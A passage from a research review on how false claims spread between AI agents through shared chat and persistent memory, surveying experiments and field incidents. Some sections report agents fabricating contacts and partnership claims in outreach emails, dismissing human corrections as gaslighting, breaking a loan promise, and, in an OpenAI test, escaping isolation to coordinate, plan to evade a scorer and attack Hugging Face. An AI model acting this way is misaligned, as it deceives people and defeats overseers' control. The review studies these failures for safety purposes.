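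A smaller analysis with the models in other orders helps to separate the two effects. When GPT-5.3 wrote last, the final scores were 0.326 and 0.338, depending on the order of the other two models. These are about 0.09 lower than GPT-5.3's score as first agent. Later agents therefore do seem to have improved the score, but they account for only about 0.09 of the total fall of 0.15. The remaining 0.06 probably reflects the choice of Llama 3 as the last writer.

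Although the hallucination score improved along these chains, factual accuracy, which Jamshidi and colleagues measured as agreement with reference facts, fell from 0.789 to 0.769. A single agent reached 0.792. The two measures can move in opposite directions because the hallucination score depends partly on how closely a claim's wording resembles a reference fact, not simply on the proportion of false claims. Even a perfect match can score above zero, and an agent can lower the score by replacing a specific claim with a vaguer one.

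When individual claims were tracked from one agent to the next, 35% were corrected, 19% became less wrong, and 7% became worse. Another 21% were false claims that survived, and agents dropped 11% altogether. In about 4% of cases, an agent damaged or needlessly removed a true claim.

The topics probably made correction easier. Every model has learned a lot about photosynthesis, so an agent can recognise a false claim about it without looking anything up. It can't use its training to check whether a company's data source moved last month. Agent teams use shared memory largely for facts that training doesn't cover, such as dates, file locations, test results and decisions. The falling scores are therefore much weaker evidence that errors would be corrected in a team that relies on a project log than in one that drafts an encyclopaedia article.

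The main experiment also did not follow any particular false statement from its source. Jamshidi and colleagues describe runs with planted errors as part of their design but give no separate results for them. Their averages can therefore fall even if a few errors spread to every later agent, as long as the agents correct enough of the others.

### Reporting an error without adopting it

Agents have to mention an error to discuss it, so a researcher who counts every mention as an infection will find more infection wherever agents communicate more. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) reports this mistake in Rodrigues's own earlier work and withdraws that work's main claim.

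Three agents planned a trip for two people. A planner wrote the itinerary, a booking agent handled flights and hotels, and an advisor covered weather and restaurants. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city and airport. In one condition the agents did not exchange messages, and in the other each agent's output went to both teammates. Another language model judged the outputs against six facts about the trip and flagged every fact that an output contradicted.

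The first version of the paper used an earlier form of this experiment. It reported that sharing all outputs raised a hallucination rate from 0.492 to 0.658, and called this contamination. The outputs from those runs were not saved, so they can't be scored again. In a later, unpublished set of runs whose outputs were saved, the average share of the six facts that the judge flagged rose from 0.289 to 0.554.

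Suppose the trip is to Barcelona. If the planner writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona", it mentions the wrong city without adopting the error. If it instead schedules a visit to Belém Tower, which is in Lisbon, it adopts the error without naming the city. A search for the word "Lisbon" would flag the first case and miss the second. The original judge also flagged the first case, because its instructions were to flag any statement incompatible with the facts.

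Rodrigues had three models from different companies relabel the saved outputs. For each fact, the models decided whether the output asserted a wrong value, only attributed it to another source, gave the right value or didn't mention the fact. A label counted if at least two models agreed. In the main comparison, sharing outputs now changed the rate of asserted errors by −0.021, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.046 to +0.004. When Rodrigues also counted attributed errors, sharing increased the rate by 0.200, close to the original result.

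The teammates' outputs explain the difference. The planner and advisor wrote 50 of the scored outputs after seeing the booking agent's wrong city. The judges labeled 49 of these as attributing the wrong city to another agent or source and one as giving only the right city, so none asserted the wrong city.

A little arithmetic shows how far mentions alone can raise such a score. The planner and advisor wrote five of every eight outputs that the judge scored, and two of the six facts, the city and the airport, depended on the booking agent's mistake. If every one of their outputs mentioned both wrong values, the score would rise by

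5/8 × 2/6 = 0.208.

The measured contribution was 0.204. The contamination score was close to the highest value the teammates could produce on these two facts, even though none of them had adopted the false statement.

Reading its teammates' work made even the booking agent less likely to assert the wrong city. It did so in 96% of its outputs when it received no messages and in 80% when it could read their work. In the other 20%, it reported the conflict, although its instructions told it to give the wrong details in every update.

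Some outputs are harder to label. One planner used the heading "Destination: Lisbon, Portugal (per Booking Agent)". The judges counted this as an attribution, but an agent that read only the heading would probably plan for Lisbon. An earlier reading found six outputs that went further than a plain report. Even if all six count as adoptions of both the wrong city and the wrong airport, the effect is only +0.004. Cautious labeling doesn't guarantee that the next reader will treat the claim with caution, and the experiment did not examine what a summary of such outputs would contain.

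The teammates were well equipped to resist the error because they had the correct destination and their prompts asked them to point out discrepancies. To see whether these requests were responsible, Rodrigues removed them and ran new trials. Sharing outputs still lowered the rate of asserted errors, by 0.082 if both judges had to agree and by 0.020 if one judge was enough. The requests therefore can't be the whole explanation. The correct destination, which remained in the teammates' own instructions, may be more important.

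The new trials also included the original prompts, where the result depended on how the two judges' labels were combined. There was a decrease of 0.051 when both judges had to agree, and an increase of 0.016, with a confidence interval just above zero, when either judge's label was enough. In the earlier runs with Llama agents, teammates asserted the wrong city in two of 40 outputs. Teammates therefore probably do adopt the false statement sometimes, but far less than the withdrawn claim suggested.

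When the agents were Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, sharing outputs clearly reduced asserted errors. The rate fell from 0.156 to 0.018 according to one judge and from 0.212 to 0.047 according to another, with 16 trials in each condition. Both judges were also Claude models, and no person has yet checked the labels in any of these experiments. The result suggests that strong agents can use each other's messages to correct a mistake when some of them have the right information. It doesn't show what they would do if the only correct record were a letter that nobody reopened.

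The same objection applies to some of the other experiments, to varying degrees. Becker and colleagues mostly avoid it because they count the answer that an agent gives as its own. Their factual questions are a partial exception, because software searched each answer for the intended wrong name, and an answer that explicitly rejected the name could count as adopting it. This affects their figures on how the error spread, but not their comparison of accuracy between debate and voting.

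The experiments on damaged messages are less vulnerable to this problem, since Zhou and colleagues judged whether the task succeeded and counted altered information as a consequence only if an agent accepted or used it. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, later agents had more earlier claims to dispute, and software might extract a disputed claim as if the agent had asserted it. That error would raise the later scores, so it can't explain why they fell.

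Xie and colleagues' fully infected teams are harder to judge. Their codeword experiment counted only mentions, but their test with the false notice excluded outputs that explicitly rejected it. An agent that wrote "according to the notice, the data source has moved" neither rejected the notice nor necessarily relied on it. Rodrigues would label that output as an attribution, while Xie and colleagues' rule could count it as an adoption. Code that loads its data from the wrong place is much clearer evidence, because the program depends on the error. Someone would have to label the logs again to find out how many of the infected outputs were code of that kind and how many were reports.

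## Experiments on memory that outlives the task

In most experiments so far, the team's shared record lasted only as long as the task, and so did any error in it. But *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mistake in persistent memory can affect an agent's work long after the session that produced it.

Suppose the Lisbon team closes its project by saving a lesson in persistent memory: "This venue writes the month before the day." The note repeats the plan's misreading, but now applies it to every letter the venue sends. A year later, an agent booking a dinner there searches the memory for the venue's name. The database returns the note because its wording resembles the query, regardless of whether it is true. The note doesn't mention the letter it was based on, and the agent that wrote it has stopped running, so the new agent can't ask where the lesson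 came from.

This gets worse as memories age. Ding and colleagues note that a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence just because it matches the query more strongly, and that nothing marks it as out of date. In the 435 works they surveyed, researchers paid more attention to storing and retrieving information than to correcting or removing it. The experiments below simulate the passage of time by starting a new task or running hundreds of tasks in a row.

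### Copying past work

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how agents use records of their own work. After each task, an agent stored the task and its solution. For each new task, it retrieved one to four similar old tasks and used their solutions as examples. One agent answered questions about hospital records by writing code, another planned a car's path for the next few seconds, and a third identified attacks in network traffic. Each agent worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, mostly with the model GPT-4o-mini. The agents worked alone and the researchers planted no errors, so only an agent's own earlier mistakes could mislead it.

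Agents that added every result to their memory did no better than with only a small, fixed set of examples, and two did worse. The hospital agent's accuracy fell from 16.9% to 13.0%, so nearly nine in ten of the answers it added were wrong. The driving agent's success rate fell from 40.5% to 32.5%, and the network agent's stayed at 60%.

The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the new solution resembled the old one. This alone doesn't show that the agents copied, because similar tasks often have similar correct solutions. Xiong and colleagues got better evidence by rerunning the driving agent with the same retrieved examples, but with correct paths in place of the agent's own. The agent did better at once, and when it stored everything, the gap between the two versions widened during the run. Errors in memory were causing new errors, which then entered the memory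 too.

Copying also makes such a memory useful. The hospital agent's accuracy rose to 38.9% when only solutions that matched the known answers entered its memory.

An agent might also pick up a habit from records that contain no errors. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) tested whether an evaluator's bias can reach an agent that the evaluator never judged. A first agent wrote four answers to each question, an evaluator with a planted preference for long answers chose one, and a second agent read the chosen answers as examples. Liu compared the second agent's answers with those it gave after reading a neutral store. The answers differed for DeepSeek V4-Chat, the oldest of the three models, but not for DeepSeek V4-Pro or, in a single run, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A second planted bias, towards phrases such as "studies show", did not spread in any of the 15 controlled runs.

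The one positive result is hard to interpret. The preference for length had made the stored answers only eight words longer on average (298 against 290). Liu reports the effect as a distance of 13.18 between two sets of evaluator scores, but the paper defines these scores as running from 0 to 1, so the distance could not exceed 1. The exact zeros for the newer models are also odd, since different examples would normally change an answer's length at least slightly. The study is therefore weak evidence both that such habits spread and that newer models are immune.

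### Lessons that a model keeps rewriting

After each task, many memory systems have a model condense what happened into a general lesson and merge it with earlier lessons, rather than keep a full record. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this on puzzles from ARC-AGI, where the solver must work out a hidden rule from a few example grids. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. They then showed it the same puzzles one at a time, with the correct solutions, and had it update its lessons after each. After ten rounds of this, the model solved just over half of the 19.

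When the model instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. Both cases used the same correct solutions, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the damage. Here too the errors arose by themselves, in notes that one model both wrote and read. The researchers measured whether the model solved the task.

The fall from 100% exaggerates the harm, because the researchers picked puzzles the model had already solved, and a model that solves a puzzle once may fail the next time. They repeated the test ten times with 33 puzzles. The model solved them in 58.5% of attempts on average without memory, compared with 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten.

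Although the overall change after one round was small, the model stopped solving some puzzles entirely. Without memory, it had solved each of the 33 puzzles at least once in ten attempts. With memory, it never solved 11 of them, which means that it solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The model may have solved some of the 11 by luck before, but the memory seems to have turned occasional failures into consistent ones. Neither rerunning such a task nor taking a vote among several agents that had all read the same lessons would help much.

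Stronger models don't avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues let four recent models freely inspect, edit and delete their own notes. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40% without memory, peaked at 58% with it, and fell to 48% after 400 steps. The corresponding scores for GPT-5.5 were 78%, 80% and 68%. Measuring from the peak overstates a decline, since the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck, but GPT-5.5 also ended ten points below its score without memory.

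Lessons often failed because they left out the conditions under which they held. In a simulated household, lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. In a simulated online shop, one stored routine led an agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now", and deleting it raised the agent's success rate. The Lisbon team could easily write the lesson "Send invitations four weeks ahead", which is sensible for a workshop with local guests but not for a conference whose speakers need visas.

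### Rules that held for someone else

Conditions about who gave an instruction are especially easy to lose. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that serves several people and keeps one memory for all of them. One user gives an instruction that is reasonable for that user's purpose, and the agent later applies it to somebody else. They call this unintentional cross-user contamination. The error arises when the agent treats a memory that was accurate when written as a general rule.

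Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of memory, both with GPT-4o. The first was the memory of a version of the hospital agent that Xiong and colleagues used. It stored each question with background knowledge and the code that had answered it, then retrieved the four entries most similar to a new question. The second was the conversation history in a simulated Slack workspace, where the agent saw everything that earlier users had said. The researchers wrote 34 instructions and paired each with up to three later tasks that the agent could do correctly without the instruction. They ran each pair three times. The table shows the share of later runs that went wrong for two hospital databases (MIMIC-III and eICU) and for Slack.

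| Type | Example from the hospital agent | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic: what a term means | One user counts microbiology cultures as lab tests, and they then appear in another user's list of the most frequent lab tests | 59.3% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Transformation: how to process or present a result | One user wants only "zero" or "nonzero", and another who asks for a number of visits is told "nonzero" instead of 1 | 68.9% | 66.7% | 20.0% |
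| Procedural: how to do the work | One user counts each procedure once per patient, and another who wants every occurrence gets a ranking based on the same rule | 44.4% | 63.6% | 66.7% |
| All types | | 59.6% | 70.7% | 57.4% |

With the eICU database, 98% of the failures were wrong answers that looked like any other answer. With MIMIC-III, which has a more complicated structure, the borrowed code often broke, and 41% of the failures produced no answer, which the user notices.

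These rates don't estimate how often this happens in practice. The hospital agent retrieved four of the five entries in its memory, and the researchers had made the planted entry similar to the later question, so the agent was almost certain to read it. With thousands of entries in memory, the agent might never retrieve the planted one, although it probably still would if a colleague asked nearly the same question. The rate for each individual type is also based on only three to seven instructions.

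A further problem with the Slack result is that an agent that applies one user's rule to the next user may be doing just what the first user asked. Seven of the nine instructions there contain "always" or "never", and one begins "In our workspace". In one example, the agent has learned that #general is only for official announcements. When a later user asks it to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which is #general, the agent posts it in #random. The researchers count this as contamination, but a new employee who had heard the same rule might well have done the same. Most of the MIMIC-III requests were tied to a purpose, such as "for our billing summary", so carrying them over to another user is more clearly a mistake.

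In both settings, the researchers measured what the agent did with the instruction. They compared the hospital agent's answers with the correct ones. For Slack, another model judged whether the agent followed the earlier user's rule, and merely mentioning the rule would not normally have counted.

Yang and colleagues also tried removing such instructions before storage, which worked much better for conversations than for code. Removing the description of a rule can leave the rule itself in the code, and then even a careful reader of the text would find nothing wrong with the entry.

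### False memories from a group

In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) studied errors that a group actively supports, whereas hospital staff who want different kinds of count aren't trying to convince each other. They named their subject after the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory. The standard example is the belief that Nelson Mandela, who died in 2013, died in prison in the 1980s.

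The ManBench benchmark has 4,838 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history, common misconceptions, general knowledge and sport. A model first answers each question alone, then answers again after reading messages from other agents that all support the most plausible wrong option. The study used four versions of this second step, each pairing one of two kinds of group with one of two kinds of memory.

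In a generic group, the other agents have no special roles and argue for the wrong answer in turn. In a role-based group, one agent proposes the wrong answer, a second adds invented details, a third agrees, a fourth endorses it as an expert, and a fifth expresses doubt before being persuaded. In the short-term version, the tested model answers in the same conversation. In the long-term version, the conversation is reduced to a short summary of its conclusions, and the model answers in a new conversation with only that summary as background.

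The table shows the percentage of wrong answers for six of the 13 models.

| Model | Alone | Generic, short-term | Generic, long-term | Role-based, short-term | Role-based, long-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18 | 36 | 14 | 42 | 39 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20 | 29 | 24 | 46 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 56 | 48 | 64 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 | 63 | 52 | 58 | 55 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 | 69 | 58 | 75 | 72 |
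| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 70 | 88 | 100 | 66 |

Most of the errors remained after the move to a summary. The error rate fell for nearly every model, but usually by only a few points, and in all but one case it stayed above the rate for the model alone. GPT-5 made fewer mistakes after a generic group than it had without any group, possibly because writing the summary gave it a chance to reconsider.

Xu and colleagues also report a "reality shift rate", the share of questions that a model got right alone and wrong afterwards:

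σ = (questions right alone but wrong after the group) / (questions right alone).

For GPT-5 in the role-based group, the paper reports a short-term rate of 31.0% and a long-term rate (σ) of only 1.7%, and concludes that the model keeps false memories from becoming stable beliefs. This long-term rate conflicts with the reported error rates. GPT-5 answered 82.4% of the questions correctly alone, so losing 1.7% of those would give an error rate of at most 19%, but the paper reports 39.3%. If that error rate is correct, σ must be at least 26%. The same conflict affects ten of the 13 models in this condition and none in the other three conditions, so the claim that GPT-5 resists false memories in the long term is supported only for generic groups.

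The long-term version tests whether an error survives compression into a short summary, much like the one the Lisbon orchestrator received. The study attributes the lower long-term rates to "memory decay", but no time passes in the experiment in which anything could decay. The model also doesn't have to find the summary among other notes.

Good general knowledge gave the models little protection. On general-knowledge questions, they were wrong only 9.4% of the time when alone, but they abandoned 48% of their correct answers when in a conversation with a generic group. An error can therefore spread even when the model reading it could have corrected it from training. However, these groups did not resemble colleagues who make an honest mistake, because every message was written to mislead and no agent in the group disagreed to the end. Each test also involved only one real agent, with the others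 scripted, so the experiment measures how often a single agent adopts an error, not how the error moves through a team.

Larger role-based groups were not always more persuasive. In tests with GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, errors peaked with six agents and then declined. With nine or more, the models did better than they had alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that a large, coordinated group made the models suspicious. That's possible, but the speaking order also changed at nine agents. This was the first group size at which the agent that doubts and then gives in did not speak last, and Becker and colleagues' debates showed how much speaking order can matter.

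### Articles that outlast their author

In a real network, an agent that adopts an error may publish it, and others may then find it without encountering the original source. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility experimentally in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. Six agents discussed a claim for ten rounds. One, the fabricator, had instructions to promote it, and the other five had no instructions to favour either side. In each round, the agents searched a small simulated web, read messages from their neighbours, stated whether they accepted the claim, and updated a private memory that no other agent could read. The fabricator published an article every round, and so did any other agent that accepted the claim.

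The 540 claims were all false and concerned things that don't exist, such as a fitness wristband called the Xiaomi Smart Band Rowan. When asked directly, the ten models accepted at most 9% of the claims. After ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted an average of 35%, Claude Opus 5 40%, GPT-5.5 50% and Qwen3-32B 94.5%. Four Qwen models accepted 82% of the claims that contradict logic, mathematics or physics, though they had accepted none of these when asked directly.

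In the first round of one recorded run, an agent running GPT-5.5 found the fabricator's article about the Rowan wristband and two pages about other Xiaomi products. It answered "uncertain" because "independent evidence is insufficient". In the second round, a neighbour told it that the claim was true, citing the fabricator's article. Its search now returned three articles about the wristband, written by the fabricator, that neighbour and another agent that had accepted the claim. The agent then accepted the claim and published its own article. The number of sources had grown from one to three without any new evidence, and the agent made the same mistake as the Lisbon checker, which compared two documents with a common origin.

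To find out which route mattered most, Yu and colleagues switched off some of them in runs with Qwen3-8B.

| Information available | Claims accepted |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 4.1% |
| Private memory | 6.6% |
| Conversation | 27.5% |
| Conversation and private memory | 29.8% |
| Web search | 85.0% |
| All three | 84.4% |

The shared web accounted for almost all of the effect. The low figure for private memory alone doesn't show that private memory is safe, because an agent with neither conversation nor search never hears any argument for the claim and so has nothing false to remember. It is more useful to compare conversation with and without private memory, which differ by only two points. But the fabricator kept talking in every round, so the agents hardly needed to remember what it had said.

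The agents' own articles mattered less than the Rowan example suggests. When only the fabricator could publish, acceptance was 83.1%, almost the same as before. The fabricator wrote enough on its own to fill the search results. Republishing would probably matter more if an honest agent had made a single mistake and then moved on to other work.

In another set of runs, the fabricator stopped after five rounds, but its articles and the other agents' memories remained. Over the next five rounds, acceptance changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility, for both models tested (Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B). The earlier calculation predicts this for a store that nobody purges, because the error can persist after the fabricator stops. The runs don't establish whether the articles or the private memories sustained the error, but the table suggests it was the articles.

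As in Xu and colleagues' study, the error was a deliberate lie, and no page on the web denied it. An agent could find real Xiaomi wristbands but no statement that the Rowan didn't exist. The quality of the lie also seems to matter. When the weak model Qwen3-8B wrote the lies, Claude Opus 5 accepted 10% of a sample of 100 claims, compared with 47% of the full set when another copy of Opus 5 wrote them. A capable agent's honest mistake may be as well written as Opus 5's lies, and it usually comes with a sincere explanation.

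An agent can adopt a claim in a discussion without acting on it later, so Yu and colleagues followed 260 of the claims with a request for three recommendations, such as three wristbands. Claude Opus 5 included the nonexistent item in 15% of its answers, GPT-5.5 in 36% and Qwen3-32B in 76%. When the agents could search again before answering, the rates fell by only two to five percentage points, probably because they found the same articles again.

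## Reports from systems in use

Ward (2026), in *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, describes an agent that followed a false note during ordinary paid work. Philip Ward runs a team of agents that write software and save documents in a shared space for later agents to read. While reading one agent's reasoning as it appeared, Ward saw a line that read roughly "Phil decided I need to do it this way." Ward had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. When Ward stopped the agent, it couldn't tell where the line had come from. It then corrected the document and carried on as Ward wanted.

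Ward blames an earlier agent and reports that the same thing has happened a few times. Ward does not quantify the loss, which was probably small in this instance because the interruption came early.

Models often describe joint work with phrases such as "we decided" or "you approved", and an agent that records its own choice this way wrongly attributes it to the user. Ward argues that the next agent might question an ordinary note but will defer to a human decision, because it was trained to. In this case, the false part of the note was the record of who made the decision, which is meant to help readers check it. Xie and colleagues' experiment is consistent with Ward's argument, since claims presented as company policy reached the final product far more often than claims presented plainly.

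This is weak evidence because it is one person's account on a personal blog. Ward is in the best position to say whether they made the decision, but not to say how the note arose. The note may have begun as a garbled version of something Ward did say.

Another single-operator blog, wildpines' *All My Agents Became the Same Person* (2026), is even weaker evidence. Its unnamed author ran several agents on separate research areas and found that they had all reached the same conclusion. The author spent a day tracing it to one agent, whose view had spread through a shared memory store, a bulletin board and a feature that let agents read each other's current state. Removing that view meant deleting dozens of entries. The author noticed the problem only because every agent agreed, and suspects that agreement among three agents out of five would have looked like independent support. The post includes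 no logs, and the author doesn't state what the conclusion was or whether it was false.

### The list of 93 contacts

The AI Village, a public project run by the research group AI Digest, has much better records, and anyone can read its logs. Agents from several companies each have their own computer and memory file, and they share a group chat and online documents.

In spring 2025, four agents were organising an event in San Francisco to celebrate their story "Resonance". AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* recounts how OpenAI's model o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as a request to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people told them that it had never existed. Claude Opus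 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk.

Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that each agent spent more than eight hours on the search. The agents ran for two hours each weekday, so they lost about a sixth of their total project time. The event still took place, with 23 guests.

A project administrator eventually explained to the agents that one of them had probably made something up and "then you all recorded it to your memory". The error had spread to the other agents through the chat, but each of them also had a private copy that it reread at the start of every session, and a correction in the chat didn't delete those copies. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* dates the administrator's message ten days after its first entry about the list.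 The message was about lost responses to a sign-up form, so the belief may have changed form and lasted longer than four days. However, a Claude model wrote the timeline's summary, and the earlier date may be wrong.

Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, explains in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* how doubts disappear from the agents' memory files. After 40 actions, an agent chooses what to save, and when its memory file gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary. Within a session, agents often notice that something doesn't fit and go back to their action logs. After several summaries, however, an entry such as "I checked the document thoroughly" may remain without the doubts that once went with it.

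Kozobarich also describes what may be the same incident, in which agents spent a whole day searching for a document that didn't exist and took people's corrections for gaslighting. Their logs recorded the search, and the agents treated this as evidence that the document had existed. An agent later wrote a history of the Village in which the group "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". A new agent that reads this history is given both the error and a reason to resist correcting it.

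In a later game, the agents voted out a teammate that had had a technical failure. An administrator confirmed the next day that the failure was real. The agents acknowledged this, but one still wrote in its memory that the teammate had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

Tekofsky reports that the team removed o3 after months of such inventions, and that OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 had not shown the same habit. That makes a false list less likely to appear, but it doesn't show that the other agents would now question one.

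### An accurate memory that gave way

A stronger model can also abandon a true belief because of a weaker model's report. Davis (2025), in *The Best Lack All Conviction*, reconstructs such a case from the Village's chat on 27 November 2025. Davis had left a comment on Claude Opus 4.5's blog asking whether the model was too gullible, and Opus had replied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought the comment was on its own blog, searched its four posts and found nothing. At 10:54 it announced in the chat that it had discovered a "false completion", work that an agent wrongly believes it has done.

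Sonnet was right that the comment wasn't on its blog but drew the wrong conclusion. Four minutes later, Opus pointed out that the comment would have been on its own post and went to check. The website showed an empty reply form where Opus expected its answer, so Opus told the other agents that it had hallucinated the reply. It then answered Davis a second time and discovered that both replies were there, but still published an article repeating the false claim of a hallucination. A reader pointed out the mistake, and Opus told the other agents at 12:01, after the error had taken up about an hour.

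Davis attributes the mistake to Opus readily believing Sonnet. That is probably part of the cause, but Opus also went back to the source and misread it, perhaps because the report had led it to expect nothing there. By the time Opus wrote the article, it had the contrary evidence in its context, as agents did in many of the research traces, but it used only part of that evidence.

### A rejection that became an endorsement

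In October 2025, the Village's agents built a website that checks which benefits a person may be eligible for and offered it to charities. Heifer International replied with a polite rejection, which Kozobarich thinks was probably automated. The agents recorded this rejection in memory as "social proof" that the tool was useful, to include in all further outreach. By the end, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

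AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that GPT-5 made similar claims about Heifer in its seven emails, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's seven emails were truthful. Tekofsky estimates that the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails during this project and a later one. Most contained invented claims about partnerships or users, but only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also made up many of the addresses. The project team discovered this and changed the agents' guidance.

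The memory entry explains why the Heifer claim kept returning, but not why it grew. Some of the growth may have been deliberate fabrication. Tekofsky's team searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. The team doesn't link these cases to the Heifer emails.

### A label for other people's messages

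A description of someone's motives is harder to check than a mailing list. In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, floomf2653 argues that one such description led Claude Opus 4.6 to break a promise in August 2026. Opus 4.6 had borrowed about 5,000 units of play money on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The day before the loan was due, Opus 4.6 was considering selling investments at a loss to repay it. Someone then broke into its account and moved most of its money.

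That afternoon GLM-5.2, the agent responsible for the other agents' well-being, wrote in the shared chat that Opus 4.6 faced a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". About half an hour later, Opus 4.6 changed a line in its memory from ignoring spam to ignoring "ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". The next day, it said it would not repay the loan even if someone gave it the full amount. Many of the messages it now dismissed were reminders that it owed the money, some with gifts to help it pay.

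floomf2653 is a pseudonymous observer who links to time-stamped logs, so the order of events is reasonably well supported. The cause is less certain. Opus 4.6 had refused an hour before GLM-5.2's post to send all its money to the creditor, on the grounds that the request had come through another agent. It also explained its final refusal by the damage that repayment would do to its balance. Nor was the label plainly false, since the break-in was real and floomf2653 accepts that some of the pressure was malicious. The case is best read as a one-sided summary that probably hardened a decision already under way.

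### OpenAI's message board

The largest set of posts comes from a July 2026 incident that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI was testing agents on a security benchmark and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 of these agents then attacked the company Hugging Face.

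Although the board was unsanctioned, many of its posts contained methods that worked, and in several cases other agents reproduced a result before building on it. The investigators sorted posts by purpose, not accuracy, so they can't say what share were mistaken.

Much of the work was based on a mistaken belief about scoring. Many agents had tasks that couldn't be solved as intended, and they had worked out another way to produce the required answers. They concluded from the benchmark's research paper that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way, so they started large projects to get past this check. As far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they had.

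The founder of the board passed this belief on in a handover to a second agent, which had the same task and a larger budget. The second agent read in the notes that its predecessor had already inspected some source code, and decided "I don't need to check that". The investigators don't report whether that inspection was sound. The second agent became a leading coordinator, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that could be traced back to it. Some agents may have formed the same belief from reading the research paper, so it isn't clear how many adopted it from the board.

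Other mistakes on the board didn't last. The agents' working environments sometimes restarted without warning, and one agent claimed to see a pattern and predicted the next wave of restarts. The prediction failed, and other agents quickly rejected it. An earlier theory, that a lack of computer memory caused the restarts, lost support as agents reported counterexamples. Any agent could test these ideas by waiting, but it could test the belief about the scorer only by submitting its answer, after which it stopped running and normally couldn't report what had happened.

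Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that nobody caught for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators warn that other errors probably remain. The messages they quote are therefore more reliable evidence than their overall account.

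Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports a similar spread through a library shared by 100 Google DeepMind agents, but it involved a way of cheating rather than an honest mistake, and other agents later challenged the cheating.

### Shared memory as a product

Companies now sell or give away shared memory as a ready-made component. *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) examines one that the Chinese company Tencent released in beta in August 2026. Team Memory stores facts and decisions from conversations, procedures from finished work, pages made from documents, and an index of a team's code. Entries are private by default, but their owner can share them with the whole team, selected users or a particular agent.

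The system records each entry's owner, current version and status. Procedures also go through a review before anyone shares them. But Kerner found nothing in the documentation about how to correct or retire a fact that other agents have already used, or how to decide between two agents' conflicting memories. If someone corrected the Lisbon date in such a system, a new agent could read the right version, but the scheduler would still have set the invitations for 8 March.

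Developers raised the same questions within hours of the launch. One asked which agent's memory takes precedence when two agents record contradictory facts about the same code. Their doubts about the design were reasonable, but they weren't reporting failures. Tencent's own benchmark doesn't resolve these doubts, because it tests whether an agent still applies stored information about its user after long use, not what happens when that information is wrong.

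### Which errors come to light

Tekofsky calls the Village's events "existence proofs", and the term fits all these reports. They show that agents outside designed experiments adopt each other's mistakes, and the better-documented ones show how a mistake passed from a chat message to a memory file to an action. A different run might have turned out differently. The Village has only one copy of each model, with one history of memories, so we can't tell from its records whether a behavior comes from the model's general habits or from what that copy wrote down earlier.

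People discovered or corrected most of the errors described here, with the clear exception of the restart forecasts. But people seldom write about errors that agents fix within minutes, so this pattern may not mean that agents rarely correct such mistakes themselves. The reports also leave out errors that nobody noticed. Two of the reported errors could have gone unnoticed too, since Ward was watching by chance and the wildpines author became suspicious only when every agent agreed.

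Ward doesn't report the share of sessions observed or the number of false notes caught. If Ward read along in one session out of twenty and caught three false notes, there would have been about sixty in total, assuming those sessions were typical. There may have been far fewer if Ward tends to watch the difficult jobs, where agents make more decisions.

Kerner cites a June 2026 survey in which 57% of companies had traced a confidently wrong answer from an agent to missing or inconsistent context. The figure doesn't measure how often this happened at each company, and it may include cases where the context didn't come from another agent.

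To measure an error rate, someone would have to compare every shared note with what actually happened over a known number of sessions, which could take a lot of reading. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project in which 16 agents worked on one codebase over nearly 2,000 sessions.

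## Repairs that have been tested

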